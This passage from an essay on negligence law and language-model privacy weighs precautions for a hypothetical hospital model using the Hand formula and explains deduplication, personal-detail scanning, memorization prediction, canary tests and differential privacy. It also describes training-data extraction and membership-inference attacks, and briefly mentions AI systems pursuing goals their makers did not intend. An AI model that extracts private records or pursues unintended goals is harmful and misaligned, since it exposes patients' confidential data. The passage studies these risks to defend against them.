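The patients' lawyers first propose *deduplication*, which removes repeated text from the notes, and *canary* tests. In these tests, the hospital plants made-up secrets in the notes and checks whether the model has learned them, so that it can fix the model before release. Together, the two measures cost $60,000 and cut the chance of a leak to 2%. The lawyers also propose *differential privacy*, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one record can change the model. It cuts the chance of a leak to 0.5% but makes the model less accurate, which costs a further $600,000.

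| Precaution | Added cost | Chance of a leak | Saving if a leak costs $5 million | Saving if a leak costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication and canary tests | $60,000 | 10% to 2% | $400,000 | $8 million |
| Differential privacy as well | $600,000 | 2% to 0.5% | $75,000 | $1.5 million |

If a leak would do $5 million of harm, reasonable care requires deduplication and canary tests but not differential privacy. Differential privacy becomes worth its cost when a leak would do more than $40 million of harm, or $4,000 per patient. Reasonable care therefore requires all three measures if the harm would be $100 million, perhaps because the notes record psychiatric treatment.

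The court has to weigh each measure separately. Suppose the hospital's lawyers presented all the measures as one package. At $5 million, the package would cost $660,000 and save $475,000, so it would fail, even though its cheapest part saves more than six times its cost. At $10 million, the mistake would favor the patients, because the package would save $950,000 and pass, even though differential privacy alone would cost $600,000 and save only $150,000.

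### The numbers that are hard to fill in

The estimated probability of a leak can decide whether a defendant was careless, as a hypothetical case from the Sedona Conference shows. Hackers steal patient records from a medical laboratory through a billing manager's poorly secured computer. Both sides agree that the theft would cost patients $10 million, and that securing the computer would have cost the laboratory $1.8 million a year in profit, because its largest client insisted on software that needed the weaker settings. The states suing the laboratory estimate that better security would have cut the yearly chance of a harmful breach from 29.2% to 1%, an expected saving of $2.82 million a year. The laboratory estimates a cut from 13.2% to 10.5%, an expected saving of $270,000 a year. The $1.8 million cost is less than the first saving and more than the second, so the laboratory was careless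 by the states' estimates but not by its own.

This probability is even harder to estimate for a language model. The chance that a stranger will obtain a patient's diagnosis while the model is in service depends partly on how many people use the model, what they type and whether they recognize what they receive, and extraction tests do not measure these factors. If the hospital's model had started with a 1% chance of a leak, and deduplication and canary tests had cut it to 0.2%, those precautions would have reduced the expected loss by only $40,000, and reasonable care would not have required them.

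Developers are best placed to investigate this probability, but Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages them from investigating and disclosing risks. The duty to investigate risks only partly offsets this, because a plaintiff must still prove what the missing tests would have shown.

The Sedona Conference counts whatever harm local law compensates and takes no position on whether that should include distress or lost privacy. The same leak can therefore count for a great deal in one state and almost nothing in another, where a hospital would owe its patients fewer precautions.

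Published figures do not settle the matter either. The breach surveys cited in the Commentary range from $0.58 to $200 or more per record, and they mostly measure costs to companies and their insurers. For 10,000 patients, the range is $5,800 to $2 million or more. Even deduplication would fail the test at the lowest figure, though it would pass comfortably at $200 per record.

Companies' risk assessments can also leave out other people's losses. The laboratory in the hypothetical case had estimated its own costs from a breach, but not its patients' losses. A hospital that counts only fines and bad publicity makes the same mistake.

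A defendant can count a model's lost usefulness as part of the burden of a precaution, but it has to quantify that loss. In another Sedona hypothetical, a startup holding mortgage records has postponed repairing a known flaw. An immediate repair would have cost $5,000, with a 59% chance of taking the service down for two days, which would have cost customers $35,000 a day. The expected cost of the disruption was therefore $41,300, bringing the total burden to $46,300. The repair would have prevented an expected $77,700 of harm, so the delay was unreasonable even after counting the disruption.

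The hospital would likewise have to estimate how many more mistakes the less accurate model makes and what they cost. Some of those mistakes might harm patients, such as by overlooking an allergy. Perry (2024) argues that the conventional Hand formula leaves out such harms because it counts only what a precaution costs the defendant. The New Hampshire court did count them in the telephone case, when it considered the pedestrians a live wire might kill. The law firm Shook (2020) reports an example from William Sampson, editor-in-chief of the Sedona Commentary, in which a rural clinic adds a second login step. The step protects the records if someone steals a laptop, but it might also keep a doctor from information about a patient.

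Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter rules for AI partly because it lets courts weigh benefits to the public. But a defendant cannot just assert those benefits. The laboratory in the hypothetical case cites its fast, accurate tests, but it has no coherent estimate of their value, and the states answer that its competitors offer the same service. Similarly, a hospital that says differential privacy makes its model worse should expect someone to ask whether it could have trained on fewer notes.

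### People who extract data on purpose

If a passage from the training data appears in one answer out of a thousand, an ordinary user will probably never see it, but someone who sends the same prompt a thousand times has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on whether the court, in estimating the probability of a leak, counts people who set out to extract data.

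Negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to expose others to unreasonable risk, but it gives private people no general duty to protect others from criminals. A court stated both rules in a landlord case about a sexual assault, reprinted in *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability*, part of a CALI online casebook. Choi notes exceptions to the second rule for defendants who have custody of someone or who actively increased the danger. A developer fits the exception for increased danger more easily than most landlords do, because an attacker can extract only what the developer put into the model. Pennsylvania's highest court reasoned in much the same way about the theft at UPMC.

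Once a duty exists, the formula treats other people's misconduct like any other risk. Prosser and Keeton's treatise on torts, which Guttel quotes, says to multiply the probability that others will be negligent by the harm they would cause, and to compare the result with the burden of guarding against that negligence. Hand did this informally when he wrote that the barge's owner should have expected careless work in a busy harbor.

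In the older cases, courts excused defendants more readily when the misconduct was stranger or more malicious. Hand mentioned an earlier ruling that excused the owner of an unattended powerboat after boys had maliciously untied it, though he said it had no bearing on the barge. In *Adams v. Bullock* (1919), which Grady discusses, a twelve-year-old on a bridge was swinging an eight-foot wire when it touched a trolley company's power line below and burned him. New York's highest court excused the company because no similar accident had happened before, nobody could have predicted where on the line one would happen, and guarding the whole line would have cost far too much.

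A developer would have trouble using that defense today. In 2020, researchers published an attack that extracted personal details from GPT-2, and the developer has one model to protect instead of miles of wire. Choi adds that courts have sometimes treated people who hijack a system as a foreseeable danger.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, explains that the harm need only come from a general type of risk that a reasonable person would have tried to reduce. She is discussing AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, but the principle also covers extraction, so the attacker's exact method need not be foreseeable.

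The harm must still be of the kind whose risk made the conduct careless. In Zipursky's example, a father hands his child a loaded gun and the child drops it on someone's foot. The father is not liable, because his act was careless due to the risk that the gun would go off. Extraction easily meets this requirement. If a hospital was careless because strangers might extract its patients' notes from the model, a stranger who does so has caused that kind of harm.

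These principles help a plaintiff only after she has shown that the developer was careless, and a clever attack does not prove that. The Sedona Conference accepts that an organization may be unable to stop attackers with a government's resources, and that security was not necessarily unreasonable just because a brilliant attacker found a new way in.

A sensible standard would require the hospital to expect users to ask about patients by name and moderately skilled people to copy published attacks, but not to anticipate a method that nobody has described. Because the Sedona test normally applies as of the time of the breach, the hospital has to keep up with newly published attacks for as long as it offers the model.

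### False precision and dignity

Critics object that the formula makes guesses look like measurements. Hand partly agreed. According to the Sedona Commentary, he acknowledged in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) the "inherent uncertainties" of applying a formula to things that have no common measure. He still thought it useful for showing which factor decides a case.

The Sedona Conference considers a more cynical version of the objection, that judges and jurors will choose whatever probability gives the result they want. It replies that security specialists have long estimated such probabilities and have published several methods for doing so. Its own laboratory example weakens that reply, because the two sides use the same method and their estimates of the benefit differ by a factor of ten.

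Many cases do not need precise figures. In the hospital example, deduplication and canary tests would still be justified if a leak cost only $800,000, or if they cut the chance of a leak by little more than one percentage point instead of eight. Experts are unlikely to disagree by enough to change that result. The case for differential privacy depends much more on the exact figures, so a court should trust the arithmetic less there. The Commentary accepts that courts may turn to industry custom or statutes where numbers are impracticable.

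Hindsight is another source of error. Fathom, a group that works on AI governance, notes that lay jurors may have to judge decisions an AI company made ten years earlier, when the field was young. Jurors who apply the formula must at least consider what people could have known then, but jurors who never see it may not.

The objection about dignity is more fundamental. A woman whose psychiatric notes a stranger has read has lost more than $500, yet the formula lets the hospital expose her to that risk whenever protecting her would cost more than the expected loss. Grady observes that the telephone case would have worried Immanuel Kant, who argued that people must not serve merely as means to others' welfare. The court had left telephone users at risk for the sake of pedestrians. Jurors and judges also react badly to purely numerical decisions about risk, according to the Sedona Commentary,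 which cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), the case about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and research by the economist Kip Viscusi.

After deduplication and canary tests, the hospital has done all that reasonable care requires, but its patients still face a 2% chance of a leak, an expected loss of $100,000. They bear that loss while the hospital keeps a more accurate model. The Commentary acknowledges an argument that organizations should compensate victims out of what they saved by declining a precaution, and the counterargument that this would make even a careful organization guarantee people against loss.

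Philosophers of tort law disagree about whether the formula conflicts with respect for persons. Grady cites Ernest Weinrib, who argued that it is consistent with Kant, and Gregory Keating, who would have courts require precautions even when they cost somewhat more than they save. Keating's approach would matter in close cases, such as if a leak from the hospital's model would cost $35 million. Differential privacy would then reduce expected losses by $525,000 at a cost of $600,000, and Keating might well require it.

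Part of the undervaluation comes from the law of damages, not from the multiplication. If a state awarded generous damages for distress and lost privacy, H would be larger and the formula would require more protection. For the most sensitive information, the Sedona Commentary mentions what some call a "plutonium covenant", under which the holder may have to pay for any leak, however careful it was. The Commentary also suggests that an organization should perhaps not hold some information at all. For the hospital, that could mean leaving psychiatric notes out of the training data, which would also reduce the model's accuracy somewhat but would give it no psychiatric notes to leak.

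## Removing duplicates and personal details before training

The simplest way to keep a model from storing psychiatric notes is to leave them out of the training data. A hospital that wants to train on the notes can first delete repeated text and remove names, numbers and passwords. This is much easier before training, while a developer can still search the text for a particular record.

### Matching whole documents

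The simplest method finds exact copies. Software runs each document through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. It then keeps one document per code. Identical texts always produce the same code, so the software never has to compare documents with each other. The company Reflection used this method for Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion documents left after exact matching.

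Changing a single comma produces a different code, so exact matching misses a page reprinted under a new date. Developers find such near-copies with MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap. *K2-V2* (2025), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on a model with 70 billion weights, describes the team's version. The software converts the text to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and breaks the rest into short overlapping snippets. It then applies 128 different hash functions to the snippets and records the smallest result from each, and these 128 numbers form the document's signature.

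If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of snippets in two documents, a random hash function $h$ has the property that

$$\Pr[\min h(A) = \min h(B)] = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The right-hand side is the number of snippets the documents share, divided by the number that appear in either. The share of matching numbers in two signatures therefore estimates the documents' similarity. Two pages of 1,000 snippets each, with 900 in common, have a similarity of 900/1,100, or 82%, so about 105 of the 128 numbers in their signatures should match. The software groups documents whose signatures match in enough places, and the developer keeps one document from each group.

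The K2 Team first removed exact duplicates, which cut its collection from 48.83 billion documents to 40.21 billion, and then looked for near-copies. For Beam, near-matching removed another 52.6% of the web tokens. Reflection also compares suspected pairs by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. It skips this check for some very long documents and very repetitive groups, and it accepts some false matches for speed.

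Near-matching sometimes removes personal details as a side effect. Many of the small groups of near-matching documents the K2 Team found were successive versions of one page, such as a staff list edited over the years. Because the team prefers newer documents, it tends to discard the versions that name people who have since left.

### Repeated passages inside documents

Removing duplicate documents still leaves much repeated text. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used MinHash to remove near-duplicate documents from a web dataset, then split the remaining text into pieces of about a line. Pieces that occurred only once made up 54.2% of the text. Those that occurred more than 20 times, mostly menus, copyright notices and advertisements, made up 11.1%. Pieces with a few copies were more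 varied and included ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

The established tool for this job is the suffix array, an index that finds any run of text occurring more than once. Developers commonly use it to remove repeated runs of 50 tokens or more. An index of the whole web would cost too much, so they divide the dataset into parts, called shards, and search each one separately, which means that the software never compares copies in different shards. Wang and colleagues work out what this does to a passage with $C$ copies scattered at random over $N$ shards, if the software deletes every copy that shares a shard with another. The expected share of copies that survive is

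$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

If a developer splits its training data into 100 shards and searches for duplicates only within each shard, about 91% of the copies of a passage that appears ten times survive. The developer could truthfully tell a court that it had searched for repeated passages, even though it had trained on about nine of the ten copies.

Their own method counts copies across the whole dataset. It splits documents at paragraph, line and sentence breaks, replaces numbers with placeholders so that near-identical templates match, hashes each piece and adds up the totals. It then decides how many copies to keep:

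$$T = \left\lceil 1 + (g - 1)\,\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{L}{512}\right) \right\rceil, \qquad g = C \times 0.97^{\,C-1}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the piece in characters, and the brackets mean rounding up. If a piece has 33 copies, the method keeps seven of them when the piece is 256 characters long, but only one when it is 512 characters or longer. The method also leaves any stretch shorter than 100 characters in place to avoid fragmenting documents. A 40-character line giving someone's name and employer, with unique text on either side, therefore stays on every page where it occurs.

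That rule is sensible for model quality, which is what Wang and colleagues measured. They trained a model on the same number of tokens from each version of the dataset and averaged its scores on eight standard tests.

| Treatment of the data | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| Whole-document matching | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| The same, then suffix arrays in shards | 937 billion | 52.79 |
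| The same, then one copy of each passage | 800 billion | 52.14 |
| The same, then the rule above | 905 billion | 52.90 |

Whole-document matching lowered the average score by 0.38 points, and removing repeated passages raised it by more than that. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, found a similar gain with a much smaller model, whose average score rose from 48.20 to 49.15 when they added passage removal to document matching. Differences of a point or less could be partly due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that removing repetition does not harm a model. It also reduces the collection to about a seventh of its size, which would reduce computing time correspondingly for a developer that trains on all its data only once.

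### How far deduplication reduces memorization

*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, calls deduplication standard practice and traces the evidence to two papers from 2022. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated web text produced memorized passages about a tenth as often as models trained on the same text with its duplicates. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that a model generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that appeared once. Their privacy attacks were much less successful against models retrained on deduplicated data.

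Both papers concern repetition that software can recognize. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) showed that a few small changes can hide repetition from such software. The researchers inserted made-up strings of 100 tokens into a model's fine-tuning data, repeating each string ten times with small changes. Changing four tokens, spread evenly along the string, was typically enough to leave no shared run of 50 tokens for a suffix array to find. The researchers then tested whether the model's predictions revealed which strings it had trained on, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The score was 0.90 for ten exact copies, 0.87 for ten altered copies and 0.59 for a single copy.

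Their later paper, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), expresses the effect of a near-copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy. Across four small open models, the fraction was 0.60 to 0.65 for a near-copy with 10% of its tokens replaced and 0.13 to 0.19 for one with half its tokens replaced. It was 0.83 for a copy with one stray token inserted after every 20. The paper's headline figure of 0.8 is at the upper end of a range that depends on how the copies differ. Near-copies raised the risk of extraction to a similar degree.

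Near-copies are common. In SlimPajama, a public dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 that differed by about 10%. If the effects of these near-copies on memorization add up, which may not hold for such large numbers, together they have the same effect as 1,800 to 2,400 exact copies. Removing all but one of the exact copies would then leave more than half of the total effect in place.

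For the hospital, the danger is notes that staff copy forward. If a doctor pastes yesterday's history into today's note and changes the date and the dose, whole-document matching will catch the pair only if little else has changed. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), an account of the research from Imperial College London, gives the example of colleagues who each ask a chatbot for help with the same confidential project, one with an email, another with slides and a third with talking points. If the company trains on those conversations, they all pass the usual filters. Looser matching would catch more of them but could also remove valuable data and make the model worse.

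Paraphrases appear less dangerous than exact duplicates, at least in small models. Shilov and colleagues found that memorization depended much more on shared tokens than on shared meaning. But Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that translations and other texts with the same meaning act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. Both findings can be true, because the second concerns redundancy in training generally, which is broader than word-for-word recall. Still, a developer of a very large model should not rely much on reassuring results from models with one to three billion weights.

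### Text that appears once, and text that appears everywhere

Deduplication does nothing for a detail that appears in only one document, so it would not protect the woman's phone number if the number was on a single old web page. It can also miss widely quoted passages, because the documents that quote them are otherwise different. If two book reviews of 1,000 snippets each quote the same 100-snippet paragraph, they share 100 of 1,900 distinct snippets. That makes them about 5% similar, far below the 70% or so at which Wang and colleagues treated two documents as copies. Passage matching can find the paragraph, but only if both reviewers quoted it exactly and the software compares the two reviews. Song lyrics are also hard to deduplicate, because fans transcribe them with small differences on sites with different layouts. Heavy quotation may well explain why Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the first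 *Harry Potter* book but not *Sandman Slim*, though proving it would require removing the quotations and training the model again.

A developer that knows which text it wants to keep out can do better by searching for that text directly. Reflection checks its training data against the tests it will use to grade the model, since training on the answers would make the scores misleading. It deletes any training document that contains at least 30% of the 13-token runs in a test question. The same software would work on a list of song lyrics or passages from novels. It would also delete some reviews and scholarship that quote them, which is a real drawback, but a company that already searches its data for test questions would struggle to argue that searching for a known list of lyrics was impractical.

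### Repeating good data on purpose

After removing duplicates, developers also repeat some data on purpose. High-quality text is scarce, so Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones. On average, training used the code 2.32 times and the English web text 1.51 times, with the best web pages repeated about twice. In smaller trials, favoring the best pages this way made training about 10% more efficient than sampling evenly from the pages Reflection had kept.

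The K2 Team treats the number of copies a page had on the web as a sign of its quality. After deleting the extras, it gives a page that had two to five copies a weight of 3 in the training mix, and the weight rises to 10 for a page that had more than 1,000. The team says deduplication ensures "repetition is a design choice, not an accident". The actual repetition is somewhat higher than these weights, because K2's training data also contains the same code files in three arrangements and repeats its best web pages with questions and answers attached.

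Replacing a thousand accidental copies with ten deliberate ones should greatly reduce memorization, since models rarely reproduce strings that occur only a few times. But the developer knows which documents it has repeated, so it can hardly call their memorization unforeseeable. Under the K2 Team's rule, a list of home addresses that many sites had copied would receive extra weight unless some other filter caught it. Developers could check repeated documents more carefully for personal details and give no extra weight to those that contain them, which would take little extra work.

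### Finding personal details

The traditional way to find personal details is pattern matching. Rules can match the format of an email address, a card number or a password key with a standard prefix, but they will miss a diagnosis, which has no standard format. A developer can instead train a model to label personal details from their context. The K2 Team removed personally identifiable information from its web data, a step that eliminated almost no whole documents. It also replaced the usernames in a set of chat logs with placeholders.

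Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested another approach in *Surprise Masking*, using a public reference model to look for hard-to-predict text. They give each short window of tokens a surprise score, the average training loss per token under the reference model. A random digit, with a probability of one in ten, scores about 2.3, while a word with a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1. The developer leaves high-scoring windows out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them, but they remain as context for the words that follow.

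In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model with about 20 billion weights on 11,250 invented coding chats. Of these, 10,000 contained one of 100 invented private values, such as a username, an account number or a recovery code. The attacker had the first three-quarters of each value and 128 attempts to guess the rest. The attacker recovered 66.3% of the values without masking and 2.3% with the strongest masking, while performance on the coding tests held up. Masking the same number of tokens at random did not help, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model trained to recognize set categories of personal details, did not help much.

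In a companion experiment, each of ten invented users had a harmless habit, such as adding unneeded parentheses in their code. With masking, the model copied a user's habit on 1.3% of tasks, down from about 24%. No scanner for personal details would search for parentheses, but a habit like that can identify who wrote the code.

Surprise Masking does much worse when the aim is to delete personal details from a dataset. The usual measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a detector misses real details and when it flags harmless text. Surprise Masking scored 0.471 on a collection of passwords and keys in code, better than two pattern-matching scanners but worse than two more sophisticated tools, including the Privacy Filter. On a test covering 82 kinds of personal information, its best score was 0.286, compared with 0.325 for the Privacy Filter, 0.513 for the same filter with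 an adjusted threshold, and 0.785 for a model fine-tuned for the task. All of these scores are far from perfect, so a developer cannot safely assume that a scan removed everything.

Personal details are rare, so even a detector with a low false alarm rate flags mostly harmless text. Suppose 100 of a document's 100,000 characters belong to passwords, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 999 harmless characters. Deleting everything it flagged would damage the document, while excluding those characters from the training loss would only slightly reduce what the model learns.

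Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They measured usefulness with a single coding library, and their experiments on training from scratch used a model of only 124 million weights. Masking gives no formal guarantee, and a reference model may already have trained on an email address that appears in public datasets, in which case the address is not surprising. The method therefore suits the hospital's records better than details scraped from the web.

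### Predicting what a model will memorize

Until recently, a developer had to at least begin training a model to find out which records it would memorize. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith showed in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (November 2026) that most of the information needed to predict this is already in the model before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned small models on a million sequences at a time from six sources, including emails, books, code and chatbot conversations, and counted a sequence as memorized if it passed the 50-token test.

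They then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from measurements of each sequence on the original model, before any fine-tuning, including how well the text compresses, how surprising it is, and how far the model's loss on it falls after a single training step. Most of the classifier's scores were 0.9 or higher, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier trained on one kind of text or one family of models also worked reasonably well on others, and the researchers have released theirs.

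A person who checked only the 1% of sequences that the classifier ranked as riskiest would find 92% to 99% of all memorized sequences in general web text, depending on the model. The same check would find about 30% in code and only 7% to 9% in chatbot conversations, partly because too many sequences there were memorized to fit into so small a sample.

Deleting the riskiest 10% of sequences before fine-tuning reduced memorization of web text from 0.039% to zero, of code from 3.72% to 1.87%, and of conversations from 4.87% to 2.90%. Deleting a random 10% made little difference. The loss of quality was small, with accuracy on five standard tests changing by at most 1.7 points.

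These results affect which leaks are foreseeable. It has long been foreseeable that a fine-tuned model would memorize something, but a hospital fine-tuning a model in 2027 could also find out, at modest cost, roughly which notes are most at risk. It could use the classifier to find the riskiest notes, scan them for personal details, and have someone read the ones the scanner flags. If the hospital skipped this check and a note the classifier would have ranked as high-risk leaked, it would be hard to call the leak unforeseeable.

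The argument has limits. The study is new, and the law does not expect every developer to adopt new research at once. The study also did not involve fine-tuning a model on medical notes. The classifier's predictions for larger models were less reliable when it had learned from a small one. The researchers' estimates imply that a model with ten times as many weights memorizes 2.5 to 7 times as much. Because the classifier predicts results on the 50-token test, it probably overstates what a stranger could obtain.

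A developer may also hesitate to create a list of dangerous records that a plaintiff could later use against it. A court could reduce that worry by treating a prompt, documented response to the list as good evidence of care.

### What a court could ask for at this stage

Unlike most precautions, deduplication also lowers the cost of training, and in these experiments it generally left models as good or slightly better. Its burden is close to zero, so a developer would need an unusual reason to skip it. The same applies to fine-tuning data, including a hospital's notes.

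The harder dispute will be over settings, because a pipeline tuned for quality does not necessarily protect privacy. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, keeping one copy of each repeated passage instead of several lowered the model's score by 0.76 points. A court could reasonably leave that choice to the developer for ordinary web text but require the stricter setting for records that people supplied in confidence. The court could also ask how many shards the developer used, which documents it repeated on purpose, and whether it had checked those documents for personal details.

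The precaution a plaintiff should name depends on her case. A songwriter whose lyrics appear on hundreds of sites can argue that the developer deduplicated poorly or didn't search for known works. A woman whose phone number appeared once needs to show that a reasonable scan would have found it. That is easier for a phone number, which has a recognizable format, than for a diagnosis. Since every scanner makes mistakes, one missed number doesn't prove carelessness. But the developer should be able to say how often its scanner fails on a labeled sample of its own data. Tyagi and colleagues recommend testing on such a sample before relying on their method.

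## Canary tests and differential privacy

Some personal details will get past any scanner, so a developer also needs to know how readily its training makes a model memorize them. Canary tests can measure this but don't prevent it. Differential privacy limits memorization by changing how training works, and canary tests can help check that it does so.

### How a canary test works

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) described the method that testers still use. The tester chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fills in the digits at random to make a canary. Nobody could guess these digits from general knowledge, so a model that gives them a much higher probability than other digits must have learned them in training. The tester makes many canaries and inserts some into the training data once, some ten times and others hundreds or thousands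 of times. The developer then trains the model with the same settings as the final version, because settings affect memorization.

After training, the tester ranks each canary against every other way of filling in the format, from the most probable to the least, according to the model. The canary's *exposure* is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

where $|R|$ is the number of candidates. Nine digits allow a billion candidates, so a canary in first place scores the maximum, about 29.9 bits. A canary ranked 1,000th scores about 19.9. One that the model never learned will typically land near the middle of the list and score about 1. Someone trying to guess the canary ranked 1,000th would need 1,000 attempts if they followed the model's ranking, compared with about half a billion without the model.

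Carlini and colleagues inserted the number 281265017 as a canary into five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text. The canary ranked first among the billion candidates, and the model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But the model's most probable first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a user who let it complete the sentence would probably not have seen the canary. Exposure can therefore reveal memorization that casual prompting misses.

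Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so testers usually score a random sample or fit a curve to the results. An exposure estimate from a fitted curve can exceed the theoretical maximum. In tests with about a billion candidates, extraction always succeeded when the canary's estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

Scores for different formats are not comparable, because exposure depends on the set of candidates, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) notes. A perfectly memorized four-digit code scores 13.3 bits, which is less than the score of a nine-digit number ranked 1,000th.

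Google used the test on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. The canaries were phrases of five or seven random words, inserted between 1 and 10,000 times among billions of word sequences. The model showed no sign of having memorized the rare canaries. Those inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10, which made them roughly 1,000 times as probable as a random phrase but still far too improbable to extract. A developer in 2026 therefore can't easily claim that canary testing is used only in research. According to *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), a study of models that predict people's movements, the exposure score has also influenced audits of other production systems.

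Carlini and colleagues checked that real secrets behave like planted ones by training models on the emails of individual employees at the energy company Enron. The emails they examined contained ten credit card and Social Security numbers, and the researchers extracted three.

The researchers also trained two models to nearly the same accuracy with different settings, and the models differed greatly in how strongly they memorized a canary. A developer that finds such a difference through canary tests can choose the safer settings with little loss of accuracy. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely, did not stop memorization, and neither did stopping training early, so relying on these methods is not a precaution against memorization.

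### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy compares two training runs whose datasets are identical except for one record, such as one patient's note. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for any two such datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

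The parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), often called the *privacy loss* or privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. A smaller value gives more protection. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the record makes no difference, at 2 it can multiply a probability by up to about 7.4, and at 8 by up to about 3,000. The parameter $\delta$ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

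Suppose a woman's phone number appears in one record, and a stranger's method of extracting it would succeed one time in a billion against a model that had never trained on that record. If the developer trained with $\varepsilon = 2$, the method succeeds at most about 7.4 times in a billion, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is about three in a million, plus $\delta$, which is still small. The limit holds for any extraction method, including those not yet invented. Deduplication and scanning don't guarantee this.

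The same $\varepsilon$ protects much less against a yes-or-no question. Someone who wants to know whether a patient's note was in the training data starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. An $\varepsilon$ of 2 allows that chance to rise to 88%, and an $\varepsilon$ of 8 to more than 99.9%. This matters if the dataset comes from a psychiatric clinic, because being in it is sensitive information.

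The usual way to provide the guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of examples and works out, for each one, which change to the weights would reduce the model's loss on it. This change is the example's *gradient*. The software then averages the gradients and adjusts the weights. An odd example, such as a note with a rare diagnosis, can have a very large gradient and pull the weights towards itself. DP-SGD modifies the average:

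$$g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \text{clip}(g_i, C) + \text{noise}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in the batch and $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$. Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$, which limits each example's influence on the update. The software then adds random noise in proportion to $C$, enough to hide whether any particular example was used. Accounting software totals the privacy loss over all the steps and reports $\varepsilon$ for the whole run.

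When Carlini and colleagues trained their small model this way, the canary's exposure fell from 31 to between 1 and about 3, and they could no longer extract it. The most accurate private model had a loss about 10% higher than the ordinary one, and training took 10 to 100 times as long. Exposure was still only 2.8 with so little noise that $\varepsilon$ was a billion, which guarantees nothing. The calculated $\varepsilon$ limits leakage in the worst case, and actual leakage can be far lower.

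### Estimating the privacy loss from canaries

Canaries approach $\varepsilon$ from the other direction, by showing that it must be at least a certain size. The tester inserts some canaries, holds back others written in the same way, and then tries to tell from the model which were which. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of inserted canaries that the tester identifies correctly, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of held-back canaries that the tester wrongly says were inserted. Under the definition of differential privacy, the first rate can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the second, plus $\delta$. Leaving $\delta$ aside, this gives

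$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

If the tester identifies 50% of the inserted canaries and wrongly flags 1% of the others, $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln\frac{0.50}{0.01}$, or about 3.9. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also calculates a bound from the canaries that the tester says were not inserted, $\ln\frac{1-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}$, and takes the larger of the two. In this example, the second bound is only about 0.7.

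The figure of 3.9 is exact only if both rates are, but the tester estimates them from a sample. A cautious tester would use the unfavorable end of the 95% confidence interval for each rate, which would lower the estimate to about 3.2 with 1,000 canaries in each group and about 2.0 with 100. Allowing for $\delta$ lowers it a little further.

If a developer advertises $\varepsilon = 2$ and a sound audit shows that $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.2, the advertised figure is wrong, probably because of a bug. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), an account of the library that Google uses, says such bugs are a real risk because the parts of a differentially private training system have to fit together closely, and existing libraries make this hard to build and check. An audit that finds no violation does not confirm the advertised figure, because a stronger attack might have found one.

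Choi and colleagues used canaries to test systems that put private records in the prompt instead of training on them, as a hospital might do to avoid fine-tuning. They tested both instructions not to reveal the records and methods with formal privacy guarantees. The existing methods either leaked the records or made the model much less useful, so a hospital that keeps its notes out of training still needs to test for leaks.

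### Auditing with one training run

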